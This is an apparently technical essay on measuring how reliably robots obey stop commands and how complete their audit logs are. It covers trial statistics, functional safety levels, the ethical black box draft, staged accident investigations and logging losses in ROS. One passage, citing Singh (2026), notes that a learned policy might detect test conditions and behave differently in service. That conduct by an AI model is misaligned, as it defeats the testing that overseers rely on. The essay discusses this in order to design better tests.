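The bound also requires independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) illustrates this with a learned controller in simulation, where each trial began from a new random state with new random disturbances and carried nothing over from the previous one. A physical robot can't be reset this completely, and *Physical AI* notes that its trials may share a set-up, an operator or a long period of continuous running. If a technician presses stop 300 times in one afternoon with a freshly charged radio unit, all 300 trials of the robot's response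 rely on the same battery charge, so they count as only one test of a charged battery.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for correlation between trials in the same session by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per session and r is the correlation. With ten sessions of 30 trials and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1.0 to 3.8 per cent. Spreading the trials over more days, operators and radio units adds more information than extending a session.

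*R-BED* attaches a further condition, that the trials come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Easy trials could therefore produce an excellent bound that doesn't apply to the factory floor. At least six conditions deserve a place in the test:

| Condition | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full speed | Long braking distances and loads that slide |
| Heavy load | Worn or undersized brakes |
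| Busy processor | Commands that wait because a program has no time to read them |
| Weak radio link | Lost messages and timeouts that are too long |
| Mid-grasp | Dropped objects, or a policy that finishes the grasp before obeying |
| Simultaneous commands | A new task or a second operator's "resume" that replaces the stop |

Each of the six conditions can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and 299 trials of each would come to more than 19,000. Software testers reduce the number by choosing combinations that cover every pair of conditions in all four arrangements: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. Six combinations are enough, and one of them can have all the conditions present. A test of 300 trials then has 50 for each combination, although it may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions are combined.

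No failures in all 300 trials would put the failure rate for this mix below 1 per cent, but no failures in the 50 trials of any one combination can only rule out rates above 5.8 per cent. If the robot ignores 5 per cent of commands when the link is weak and the processor is busy, there is an 8 per cent chance that 50 such trials will show no failures. The tester should publish the counts for each combination, because the overall failure rate would understate a fault that occurs in only one of them.

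Faults need their own trials, separate from those for difficult conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists faults that a tester can introduce deliberately, including wrong timestamps, processing delays, network loss, low power and a processor slowed by overheating. The tester then records whether the robot detects the fault and falls back to a safe behaviour. The survey also advises grouping these trials by cause, because 40 versions of a network failure still test only one kind of fault. Some problems, such as memory that slowly fills up, appear only in long runs, so testing a stop command in the tenth hour of work is more informative than repeating the test in the first minute.

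*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers the training and testing of robot hands, describes a protocol that also suits override trials. The testers write the success criteria first, and someone else scores the runs. To compare two versions of a policy, they alternate between them in one session without the scorer knowing which is running, and they report counts instead of percentages. The paper also mentions a test in which establishing a difference took 18 trials with a graded score and 80 with pass or fail. Latency is a graded score, so a tester can detect that a software version is slower with far fewer trials than it would take to detect that it ignores more commands.

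### Robots that stop too often

A compliance rate should be reported with a rate of false stops, measured while the robot does its normal work and nobody gives a command. A robot that never moves passes every stop test, and one that halts whenever a shadow crosses its camera does nearly as well. Qin and colleagues' benchmark has a similar rule that systems should not earn high scores by refusing everything.

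False stops accumulate over time, so it is natural to measure them per hour. If a robot works for 100 hours without one, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 per 100 hours. That allows one false stop every 33 hours, or about one in every four eight-hour shifts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates unnecessary interruptions from justified ones, which requires someone to review the cause of each stop. For example, a halt for a child behind a glass door might belong in either group.

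False stops can also inflate the compliance rate. A robot that ignores every command but halts briefly at random, on average once every five seconds of motion, would appear to obey about 10 per cent of commands within half a second and 63 per cent within five seconds. Testers can detect this with sham trials, in which they start the clock at a random moment without sending a command and count how often the robot stops anyway. *R-BED* recommends the same kind of comparison for any safeguard, using identical tests with the safeguard on and off.

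A supplier can also shorten stopping times by making the robot move slowly. The report should therefore give the robot's speed and the work it completed under the settings used in the override trials. Otherwise, the supplier could use cautious settings for the stop test and faster ones for the demonstration.

### How functional safety reaches smaller numbers

Manufacturers calculate the reliability of an emergency stop from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by pressing the button thousands of times. The method comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems.

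ISO 13849 grades the result by performance level (PL), from a to e, and IEC 62061 grades it by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 3 for machinery. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates, according to the German occupational safety institute IFA (2017). PL d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the stop from working when someone needed it. The level applies to a function in a particular design, so it can differ between stop circuits. In IFA's examples, a simple start-stop circuit with an emergency stop reaches PL c, while a chain of emergency stops with a safety module reaches PL e.

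The calculation starts with each part's rate of dangerous failures. For parts that wear out through use, Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) defines B10D as the number of operations after which 10 per cent of the parts have failed dangerously. Suppose a button has a B10D of 100,000. With one press a day, its average time to a dangerous failure is about 2,700 years. This average describes the failure rate of a large group of buttons, not how long one button will last. With 50 presses a day, it falls to 55 years, or about two dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many for SIL 2 unless something else catches them. Using the emergency stop as a routine off switch therefore makes it less reliable.

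Diagnostics, such as an automatic check for welded relay contacts, can catch many of these failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures they detect. If a circuit has five dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect 90 per cent of them in time to stop the machine, 0.5 per million hours remain. That rate meets the numerical target for SIL 2, though the standards also set requirements for the circuit's structure and the development process.

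A proof test looks for the remaining failures. Someone presses the button at regular intervals and checks that the power really goes off. Between tests a hidden failure can persist, on average for half the interval, so

chance that the stop has failed when needed ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

For the circuit above, a yearly test gives 0.22 per cent and a monthly test gives 0.018 per cent. One successful press is weak evidence about the failure rate, but it shows that this robot's stop worked that day.

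Testing alone could hardly demonstrate failure rates this low. By the same logic as the zero-failure bound, showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. The calculation, however, is reliable only if its assumptions hold. In its draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), ISO offers more flexible formulas for systems with one or two channels, but notes that they assume constant failure rates and that users must verify whether this fits their system. The assumption may not hold for a brake that wears over time.

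### Whether this reasoning extends to a learned policy

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 makes explicit the functional safety requirements that the previous edition implied, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Those requirements suit relays and safety controllers, but each step of the reliability calculation is hard to apply to a learned policy that has to obey an instruction like "not that cupboard".

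Relays fail because they wear out, and manufacturers can estimate the failure rate from thousands of identical relays. A policy's weights don't wear out, so if the policy responds wrongly to a sentence, the cause is its training, and every copy is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Functional safety engineers call this a systematic fault and deal with it through careful specification, review and testing instead of a failure rate. Ordinary safety software also has systematic faults, but engineers can check it line by line against a specification, which no one can do with millions of learned weights.

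Diagnostics don't transfer well either. A self-test can compare a relay's contacts with their commanded state, but checking whether a policy understood an instruction requires another system that understands it. A second policy adds less protection than it seems to. If two policies each miss 1 per cent of commands independently, both miss the same command once in 10,000 commands. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows only the cautious bound of 1 per cent for joint failures. Two models trained on similar data may well come close to that rate.

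A proof test shows that the relay still works. The equivalent for a policy is a fixed set of commands that the owner repeats after every update. Repeating them can catch a new fault, but the result applies only to the phrasings and version tested.

The remaining option is to estimate a failure rate per command from trials. *CORE-RL* does this with an exact interval and treats the policy as a black box. The resulting reliability claims are far weaker than those for hardware. If a policy receives one command an hour and fails to obey 1 per cent of them, it fails 10,000 times as often as SIL 2 permits. Simulation can supply more trials, but showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Those trials are useful evidence only if the simulator reproduces the situations that cause the policy to fail.

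A percentage can also be mistaken for a safety integrity level (SIL). According to IFA, the standard limits the probability of failure per use for functions needed at most once a year, and failures per hour for functions used frequently or continuously. For the first group, SIL 2 means a failure probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Sun and colleagues claim that 99 per cent accuracy satisfies SIL 2, but this fits only the first group's definition. A monitor that continuously checks a walking humanoid belongs in the second group.

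None of this affects an emergency stop that bypasses the policy, because engineers can still calculate its reliability from the reliability of its parts. Trials can support a more modest claim about the commands that only the policy can carry out. For those, 99 per cent reliability may be good enough, provided the person can still press the emergency stop when the policy gets one wrong.

Even this modest claim assumes that the policy behaves in use as it did in the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until a system has passed before interfering with it. Some cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted more on the road. A policy could also respond to signs of a test without any attacker, for example if stop commands in its training always came from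 someone standing beside a camera tripod. More identical trials would not reveal either problem. Unannounced stop commands during ordinary shifts would give the policy fewer clues that it is being tested, and the owner can keep adding these trials to the count while the robot is in service.

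## What makes an audit trail complete

How complete a robot's log is depends on what the supplier counts. The same log could record 99 per cent of motor commands, 94 per cent of larger actions such as grasps and 50 per cent of approvals. A claim that a robot logs 94 per cent of what it does is therefore meaningful only if the supplier says what it counted.

One way to judge whether an audit trail is complete is to list the events, fields and links it must contain, then count how many are there. A tester can repeat this count on every run and compare robots, but the score won't drop if the log lacks something that nobody put on the list. The alternative is to write down what an outsider would need to find out after an accident and see whether the log provides the answers. This checks the log against its purpose, but it takes people and time, and the result depends partly on their skill.

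### Counting against a list

Suppose the laboratory's mobile manipulator makes a ten-minute delivery. A tester films the run, taps the robot's data cable and finds 200 events that belong in the log, such as commands, approvals, grasps and stops. The list requires five fields for each event: the time, the action, the person who requested it, the reason and the outcome. With invented numbers, the log scores as follows:

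| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event recall | Events logged / events that belong in the log | 188/200 = 94% |
| Field completeness | Required fields filled in / required fields in the logged events | 902/940 = 96% |
| Trace-link completeness | Correct links recorded / links that should exist | 34/40 = 85% |
| Attribution accuracy | Logged events with the right requester / logged events | 141/188 = 75% |
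| Time coverage | Time the recorder was working / time the robot was operating | 598/600 s = 99.7% |

A tester can calculate field completeness from the log alone, so it is the easiest figure for a supplier to publish. Event recall needs ground truth from an independent witness, because the log doesn't show events it missed. Attribution accuracy also needs ground truth. In this delivery, two technicians shared a login, so the requester field is filled in for every logged event but wrong for a quarter of them.

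A trace link is a recorded connection between two events, such as an approval and the action it allowed. Without the link, the log may contain both events but not show that one allowed the other. An investigator could match them by time, but this would be a guess if two approvals arrived within the same second.

The percentages in the table also depend on the choice of denominator. Field completeness falls from 96 to 90 per cent if the fields of the 12 missing events count as empty, and attribution accuracy falls from 75 to 70.5 per cent if it covers all 200 events. An entry for something that never happened, such as "tray placed on bench" when the tray fell, lowers none of the five scores, so a tester should also report what share of the entries match a real event.

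The time coverage a log needs depends on how far back the investigator has to look. A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). At the end of the ten-minute delivery, a recorder that keeps only the last 30 seconds would hold 5 per cent of the trip, even if the recorder never failed.

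### Twelve missing events after a stop

In this example, the 12 missing events are all the events from the two seconds after the technician pressed the emergency stop, the period an investigator would ask about. The log includes every event from the other 598 seconds, when nothing went wrong. If the recorder had instead lost 12 of the 200 events at random, it would on average have lost fewer than one event from those two seconds, but event recall would still have been 94 per cent.

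The score also predicts the next run poorly. The 12 losses come from a single gap, so a delivery without an emergency stop would probably score 100 per cent. A supplier could truthfully report 100 per cent after testing a thousand deliveries in which nobody pressed the button.

One remedy is to give important events more weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the logged events / total weight of all events that belong in the log

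If each routine event has a weight of 1, the result depends on the weight of the 12 events after the stop:

| Weight of each event after the stop | Weighted recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 14% |

Weighting makes the gap visible, but anyone who sets the weights after seeing the log can get almost any score from it. The tester therefore has to set the weights before the test and publish them. A weighted score is useful for ranking two software versions. To decide whether a log is good enough, it is safer to report each class of event separately (here, 188 of 188 routine events and 0 of 12 after the stop) and require a minimum for each class.

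### What counts as one action

The same ten-minute delivery is one task, which might consist of 12 skills, such as grasping the tray or docking at a bench, and 150 separate motions. If the controller sends 500 motor commands a second, the delivery also involves 300,000 commands. A log that kept every command and motion but lost the task and all 12 skills would have a combined event recall of 99.996 per cent, yet it would not show what the robot had been trying to do. Event recall should therefore be reported separately for tasks, skills, motions and commands.

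An investigator has to be able to move between levels, because people approve tasks and skills but a stop takes effect in the motions. The simplest way to allow this is for each entry to identify the larger action it belonged to.

*RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that records robot actions in such a tree. It was developed for robots that test medical products for sterility, where quality rules call for an audit trail. The system doesn't prescribe the tree's branches in advance, because a robot may open the bottle before or after fetching the needle, or put the needle down and pick it up again. A checklist of rules such as "every grasp has an outcome" works for any sequence, whereas one based on a fixed sequence would mark some valid runs as incomplete and have no place for the second pick-up.

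The number of checks can also change what the audit trail records. RobAuditor decides whether an action succeeded by multiplying the confidence values of the checks on its parts, and reports success if the product is above 0.5. Suppose every check finds success with a confidence of 0.9. With three checks, the product is 0.73, so RobAuditor reports success. With seven, the product is 0.48, so RobAuditor reports a failure, although no check found one. The algorithm then collects explanations only from checks that agree with the final decision, so this failure has no explanation. The multiplication is correct if the checks are independent, but two laboratories that divide the same task differently could record opposite results.

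An audit trail should include actions that the robot proposed but was blocked from carrying out. In Qin and colleagues' kitchen example, the blocked attempt to open the cabinet is part of the evidence that the robot asked for approval before acting. But a motion planner may consider hundreds of paths a second and discard nearly all of them, and logging each one would make the other entries hard to find. A reasonable rule is to log a proposal once it reaches a check that can refuse it. A camera can't supply ground truth for refusals, because nothing moves, so the tester has to submit forbidden requests and count how many appear in the log.

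Recording human actions matters just as much as recording the robot's. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, expected that investigators would be seriously interested in any interaction between a robot and its user, but left open how much of it the robot should log. Commands, approvals, button presses and handovers clearly belong in the record.

The recorder can't capture some other human actions. *Robot Accident Investigation* follows a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, slips off a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. Its log shows that it kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators learn from the cleaner that she routinely wiped the robot with disinfectant, which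 almost certainly damaged its sensors. They also learn that Rose hadn't put on her alarm bracelet. No robot log would contain either fact, so it would be unfair to call them missing. The list should include only human actions that the robot's sensors or controls can register.

Rose's fall is also absent from the log. The paper uses the word "unevents" for things that should have happened but didn't, such as the alarm. Event recall can't capture these, because its denominator contains only what happened. When a robot ignores a stop command, the missing braking is also an unevent. The recorder can log it by writing an entry when a deadline passes without a response, such as "no deceleration within 0.5 seconds of the stop command". Without such an entry, the investigator has to know that a response was due and that the recorder was working at the time to identify the unevent.

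### The ethical black box

Aircraft investigators rely on flight recorders, which log a standard set of data. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called the ethical black box. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says the law should require this standard device in all robots and some AI systems. It would continuously record the system's internal state, key decisions and samples of sensor data, all with timestamps.

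Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned this into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. It holds three types of record:

| Record type | Number stored | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and maker, and the person responsible for it |
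| "Data data" | One | How many robot data records there are, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit, with new ones replacing the oldest | Sensor readings, motor positions, camera images, sound, commands, replies and decisions |

For each motor, the draft has one field for the position the controller commanded and another for the position the motor reached. An investigator can compare them to tell whether a robot never ordered a stop or ordered one but kept moving. Software that only processes data allows no such comparison, so *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware auditability as a requirement that digital AI does not have.

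But almost all the useful fields are optional. A robot data record must include its size, timestamps from the recorder and the robot, and a checksum for detecting errors. It can omit motor positions, sensor readings, user commands and decisions. A recorder could comply with the draft and score 100 per cent for required fields while containing nothing about what the robot did.

This flexibility is reasonable because a robot without a camera can't store images. A fairer denominator would include every field for which the robot has the part that produces the data. The draft also allows the text giving a decision's reason to be empty, so a tester who counts fields should check that they contain something.

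The draft also does little to record who had authority over a robot. It has a field for the text of a user's command but no standard field for the user's identity, although a manufacturer could add one. The fields for the robot's operator and serial number are optional. After an accident in a care home with ten identical robots, the records could show that somebody told a robot to continue without showing who gave the command.

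By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten, and commands whenever they arrive. In the draft's example, a user's "Halt" arrives at 27.1 seconds past the minute, between motor records at 26 and 28 seconds. The records would show the robot moving at 26 seconds and stationary at 28 whether it stopped 310 ms after the command, like the manipulator in the earlier timeline, or 800 ms after. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second can travel half a metre between records, so these default intervals are far too long for measuring override latency.

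The example also contains a timestamp that is presumably a copying error. The command "Run" appears between records from 38 and 40 seconds, but its timestamp is 27.1 seconds, the same as for "Halt". This record would count as complete if the only test were whether every field was filled. But an investigator who sorted the records by time would find two contradictory commands at the same instant and couldn't tell which came last.

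These faults are in a first draft published for comment. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) calls it incomplete and says it covers only the data and their format. The draft does give testers a list of fields to count against, but they would have to make most of the fields compulsory and sample the motors much faster for the count to be of much use in assessing an override.

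### Asking an outsider to explain an accident

A log can also be scored by the share of an investigator's questions that it answers:

answerability = questions answered correctly from the log / questions asked

Despite the invented log's 94 per cent event recall, an investigator could use it to reliably answer at most one of the five questions about the mobile manipulator's accident. The log doesn't show when the stop signal reached the motors, whether the arm kept moving or why the gripper let go, because all of this happened in the missing two seconds. It doesn't reliably identify who was in control, because the login was shared. It shows whether anyone had approved the swing only if the link between the approval and the swing is one of the 34 it recorded.

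The RoboTIPS project, led by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, tested ethical black boxes by staging accidents for investigators to explain. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and only the victim knew the whole script in advance. The investigators then examined the robot, its log and the witnesses' accounts. The organizers had the ground truth, which is usually missing after a real accident.

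The project based its first scenario on Rose's fall. In a pilot in April 2022, a volunteer lay on the floor of a model flat while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, wandered around. Four others played a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and a housing manager. Two researchers from Oxford investigated, and Winfield reports that they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident by combining the log with sometimes unreliable testimony. He withheld their detailed findings so that the project could reuse the scenario. The full version in July had one investigator from accident investigation and one from robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they also reached the right conclusion. Neither account describes the log's contents or identifies which conclusions depended on it.

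In June 2023, the team moved on to a scenario in which a software virus changed a toy robot dog's behaviour, distressing a girl who had become attached to it. For ethical and practical reasons, the project staged only the investigation, not the accident. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators identified the cause from testimony and the log. A log can show when a toy's behaviour changed, but evidence of the girl's distress has to come from people.

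The third accident, in February 2024, has the most detailed account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul later resumes work alone, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself.

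The exoskeleton sent 12 values to a laptop once a second. Four were readings from muscle sensors on the upper arms, two were the signals that activated the elbow motors, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day of the test, a fault prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle readings, so the log had at most two thirds of the values it was supposed to contain.

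Paul's fall was still relatively easy to explain. All the logged values dropped to zero when he fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organizers had in fact disconnected it, but the log could not show who had done so or why.

The paper calls the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss, but it later recommends a regular "powered up and working" record because a fault in the recorder could also produce zeros. The recommendation is more convincing than the earlier claim. Paul's account of a suit that resisted him and the paramedic's difficulty in moving his arm also supported the power loss, so the investigators didn't rely on the zeros alone. The regular record resembles the heartbeat on a radio stop, except that if it were absent, an investigator would know that data were missing, whereas losing the heartbeat stops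 the robot.

The scuffle remained unresolved. Mike said that Paul had pushed him with the strength of the exoskeleton, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which slightly supported Paul's account, but the investigators had little confidence in that evidence without the muscle readings. Even a log with every value present might have been weak evidence, because a quick shove could begin and end between two readings a second apart, and Paul could have pushed with his body while keeping his elbows still.

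The investigators, neither of whom was an expert on exoskeletons, also struggled to interpret the data and asked for a tool that could plot the values or replay the movements. An outsider can't establish anything independently from a log that only the manufacturer can interpret, so such a log fails as an audit trail even if no entry is missing. The investigators also thought they should have studied the log before interviewing witnesses, because it would have suggested more precise questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive yet misleading because it records only part of what happened.

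### What the staged accidents can prove

The investigators in these tests had both the log and witness testimony, so their success doesn't show how much the log contributed. A comparison would need some teams with only the log, some with only the testimony and some with both. If the teams with only the testimony did as well as the teams with both, the log added nothing in that scenario. The organizers could score every team against the script and check whether high-confidence answers were right more often than the others.

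The investigators were also less independent than ideal. They didn't know the scenarios in advance, but Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation*. RoboTIPS lists papers or articles by both investigators from the Pepper pilot among its *publications and useful links*. Winkle and colleagues had planned to exclude the project's researchers from the investigating team and to recruit a neighbour with no background in robotics, but in the pilot, people from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory filled all five roles. An investigator or witness who knows how such robots work may find the cause sooner than an ordinary insurer or safety officer.

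Three scenarios are also too few to estimate how often a log can be used to answer questions about accidents, but they are better evidence of particular gaps. The exoskeleton test exposed the ambiguous zeros, the missing muscle readings and the need for a display tool. Counting events would not have revealed any of these.

The question method and the list work best together. A robot's owner can start from the questions, write down which events, fields and links each answer needs, and give the most weight to events that several answers need. Software can then check the list on every run. A staged accident once a year, with a new script and new investigators, would test whether the list still covers what an outsider needs. Over time, the owner would probably find that the list was missing things nobody had thought to ask about, as the RoboTIPS team realized only after the exoskeleton test that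 its recorder needed a heartbeat record.

### Filling gaps by simulation

RobAuditor also reconstructs events, but with software. The robot sends its action reports and its sensor and motion data to RobAuditor, which replays the run in a detailed simulation of the robot and its surroundings. It stores the result as a story with the supporting data attached, and a person can request a summary of it at any time. The summary covers what the robot did, when, who or what took part, how it went and why. It comes as a readable document with images, and in a form that other programs can process.

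The simulation can reveal events that the robot's own account omits. Kenghagho and colleagues give the example of a robot that reports inserting a needle into a bottle cap, while the simulated forces indicate that the needle must have broken. This inference would be a valuable lead for an investigator, but it could be wrong if the simulated cap is harder than the real one. If the system logged inferred events without marking them, event recall could rise even though nobody had observed more events. Each entry should therefore show whether it came from a measurement, a report by the robot's software or a simulation.

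RobAuditor also depends on what the robot reports. Kenghagho and colleagues plan a mode that would identify actions purely from motion and sensor data, but they haven't yet integrated it. Until they do, an action that the control program fails to report could be missing from the story, even if the joint data show the arm moving.

The team tried RobAuditor on three robots with two kinds of control software. In the main demonstration, the robot failed to grasp a transparent canister because a person had moved it unexpectedly. RobAuditor recorded the failure in its audit trail and proposed a recovery plan, which the robot carried out. This shows that RobAuditor can produce an audit trail for a real task, but the team didn't compare the trail with an independent record of everything that happened, so its completeness remains unknown.

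### A recorded reason may not be the cause

An audit trail should also show why a robot acted. The ethical black box draft has a field for this and gives the example of a wheeled robot that turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". If an engineer programmed the robot to turn left when it detects an obstacle on its right, and the software writes the entry when it applies that rule, then the recorded reason is what caused the turn, and the only thing left to check is whether the obstacle was real.

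A learned policy has no explicit rule to log as the reason for an action. If a language model writes "I opened the left cupboard because the supervisor asked for a mug", that explanation fits the situation, but the action may have had another cause, such as the left cupboard being the usual one in the training data. A second model that writes explanations for the first has even less access to the cause. Logging these explanations raises field completeness, but may not help an investigator explain the action. If the model writes its reason before acting, it can't fit the reason to the outcome, but the stated reason still may not be what caused the action.

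*On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2025) discusses robots that give accounts of their own behaviour and the possibility of treating them as witnesses in an investigation. It is sensible to treat a robot's stated reason as an investigator would treat a human witness's statement, by recording it and then looking for evidence that supports or contradicts it. The reason may also matter in itself, since a supervisor who read it on a screen may have approved the action because of it.

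The draft standard suggests that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user's "Why did you just do that?" It also notes that the robot would then have to read from the recorder, which breaks the rule that data only flow into it. A separate program could read the records and answer instead, but its answer would still be wrong if the recorded reason were wrong.

*Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a better test of causes, taken from an established method called why-because analysis. An event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Rose's case, a working connection to the hub would have let the robot use the home's fall sensors, so losing the connection contributed to the missing alarm. The robot did not cause her fall, because she would have slipped from the chair even if the robot had not been there.

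With a learned policy, an investigator can sometimes test directly whether the logged reason for an action caused it. Suppose the log gives "person in the way" as the reason for a sudden swing. Many policies choose partly at random, so the investigator feeds the stored images and instruction to the same version of the policy 20 times. It chooses the swing in 18 runs. She then edits the person out of the images and repeats the test. If the policy still chooses the swing in 17 runs, the person's presence probably did not cause it. If it chooses the swing in only two, the logged reason is much more credible.

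Even a clear replay result has limits. If two causes were each enough to produce the swing, removing one changes nothing, even though it played a part. Editing a person out of an image can leave traces that affect the policy. The replay shows only which movement the policy chooses, so a worn brake or a slipping tray could still explain what happened next.

The test needs the exact images and instruction that the policy received, the policy's version and settings, and any memory it carried over from earlier steps. A stated reason can't replace any of these. The draft's default of one camera image every ten seconds would omit nearly all the images from a policy that processes ten a second. At about 0.3 megabytes per image, as in the draft's example, storing all of them would take 11 gigabytes an hour instead of 0.11. Storing every image only for the minute around each override would take about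 184 megabytes per override, so an ordinary memory card could hold the images from more than a hundred overrides.

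## How records are lost and how tests find the gaps

The invented log of the laboratory accident had no entries for the two seconds after the technician pressed stop, when the gripper opened and the tray fell. For an investigator to read about that event, a program has to detect it and send a message. The recorder then has to receive the message, hold it in memory and write it to a file, and the file has to survive until someone opens it. The event can be lost at any of these stages, and the investigator usually finds no record of it, whichever stage failed.

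### Events that never reach the recorder

Some events go unlogged because no code reports them. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), a set of testing guidelines, points out that logging depends on adding "hooks", small pieces of code that report what happens, to the software. Suppose a spring opens the gripper when the power goes off, and the only hook is in the program that sends the "open" command. The gripper opens without that command, so the log has no entry for it. The entry will be missing after every power cut, however fast the recorder is.

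Other messages are sent but lost in transit. The standard recorder for ROS 2 is rosbag2, which saves messages to a file called a bag. It subscribes to messages like any other program, so the sending program has to send it an extra copy. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how that copy affects a network in *ros2probe*. One laptop sent another about 830 megabits per second of velocity commands, motion data, point clouds and camera images over a wired link. The receiving program lost no messages when no recorder was running, but it lost 75.5 per cent when rosbag2 recorded everything on the receiving laptop. This happened because two copies need about 1,660 megabits per second and the link carries about 940.

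Most of the lighter workloads caused no loss on the wired link. On Wi-Fi, with a setting that resends lost messages, the recorder raised the program's losses from 1.8 to 41.8 per cent even with only one depth camera sending 147 megabits per second. Recording on the computer that produces the data would keep the extra copy off the network but add to that computer's workload.

A separate copy can also mislead an investigator. In another test, Yu and colleagues made the link drop 20 per cent of its traffic at random. The program and the recorder each lost about a fifth of the messages, but the recorder's bag contained 78 per cent of the messages that the program lost. If a stop command had been among them, an investigator would find it in the record and might conclude that the motion controller had ignored it, when it had never arrived. An audit trail should therefore include the controller's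 acknowledgement as well as the command.

Yu and colleagues' own tool reads packets at the receiving computer's network interface instead of subscribing to messages. It added no measurable loss and recorded exactly the messages the program received. But it can't capture messages that programs on the same computer exchange through shared memory, so on a robot with only one computer it could miss much of the traffic.

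The recorder can also run out of processor capacity. Orlov (2023), in *Improvements in data recording path*, simulated eight full-HD cameras on a laptop, producing about 1.4 gigabytes of data per second. He compared the file formats SQLite3 and MCAP, which later replaced SQLite3 as the ROS 2 default (Foxglove, *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format*). The disk could write about 2.7 gigabytes per second, but the two processor cores reserved for the recorder were often fully used.

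| Test | Load | Messages missing |
|---|---|---|
| rosbag2 with SQLite3 | 1.4 GB/s | 31% |
| rosbag2 with MCAP | 1.4 GB/s | 8% |
| SQLite3 after Apex.AI's changes | 1.4 GB/s | Almost 8% |
| MCAP after Apex.AI's changes | 1.4 GB/s | None |

Apex.AI sells the improved software, and each run lasted only 13 seconds. Longer runs may reveal problems that short ones miss. In *Benchmarking data logging strategies in ROS-integrated multi-sensor robots under network constraints*, Ben Saadi and Istenes (2025) found that with one recording method, a larger buffer raised the recording rate at first, but the rate suddenly fell after prolonged operation.

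A much smaller load can cause losses too. The camera-driven car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) was supposed to record ten images per second but recorded only 7.5 to 7.9, with gaps of up to 1.04 seconds. The small ABB arm could complete even its controlled stop in less than half that time. The radio lost only about 1 per cent of acknowledgements, so the researchers attribute most of the missing images to the software that selected them on the receiving computer.

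A separate recorder for approvals, stops and grasps, with its own queue and file, could keep working after the camera recorder had started to drop messages. It would need little space. At one kilobyte each, the 200 events of the ten-minute delivery would take up 0.2 megabytes, compared with 6.2 megabytes for one uncompressed full-HD image.

### When the stop cuts the recorder's power

Recorders usually collect messages in memory and write them to storage in batches, because this is faster. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1* (Smitterberg and Chen, 2026) describes a logger for a four-legged robot that writes about once every ten seconds. It runs on a separate laptop, so cutting the robot's power would not affect it. But suppose the mobile manipulator had a logger like this on board, and the emergency stop cut its power half a second after the press. The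 entry for the press would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, because a write would have to happen within that half second.

Writing more often reduces the loss, provided the data reach the disk. The operating system may report a write as finished while the data are still in its memory. With the MCAP settings that Orlov used, a crash can destroy only messages that the recorder or the operating system still holds in memory. But Smith (2022) warned in *Comparison of Rosbag2 Storage Plugins* that with ROS 2's default SQLite settings at the time, a power failure could corrupt an entire file. A slower, "resilient" setting put only the last few batches at risk.

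A recording can take minutes to close. In ground tests before a spacecraft experiment described in *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a compressed 5-gigabyte recording needed about ten minutes to finish after the stop signal. The engineers also saw a risk that the recording's database would be left half-written and hard to recover, so they turned compression off during recording. A technician who stops a robot and then switches it off at the wall could easily interrupt a save that takes ten minutes.

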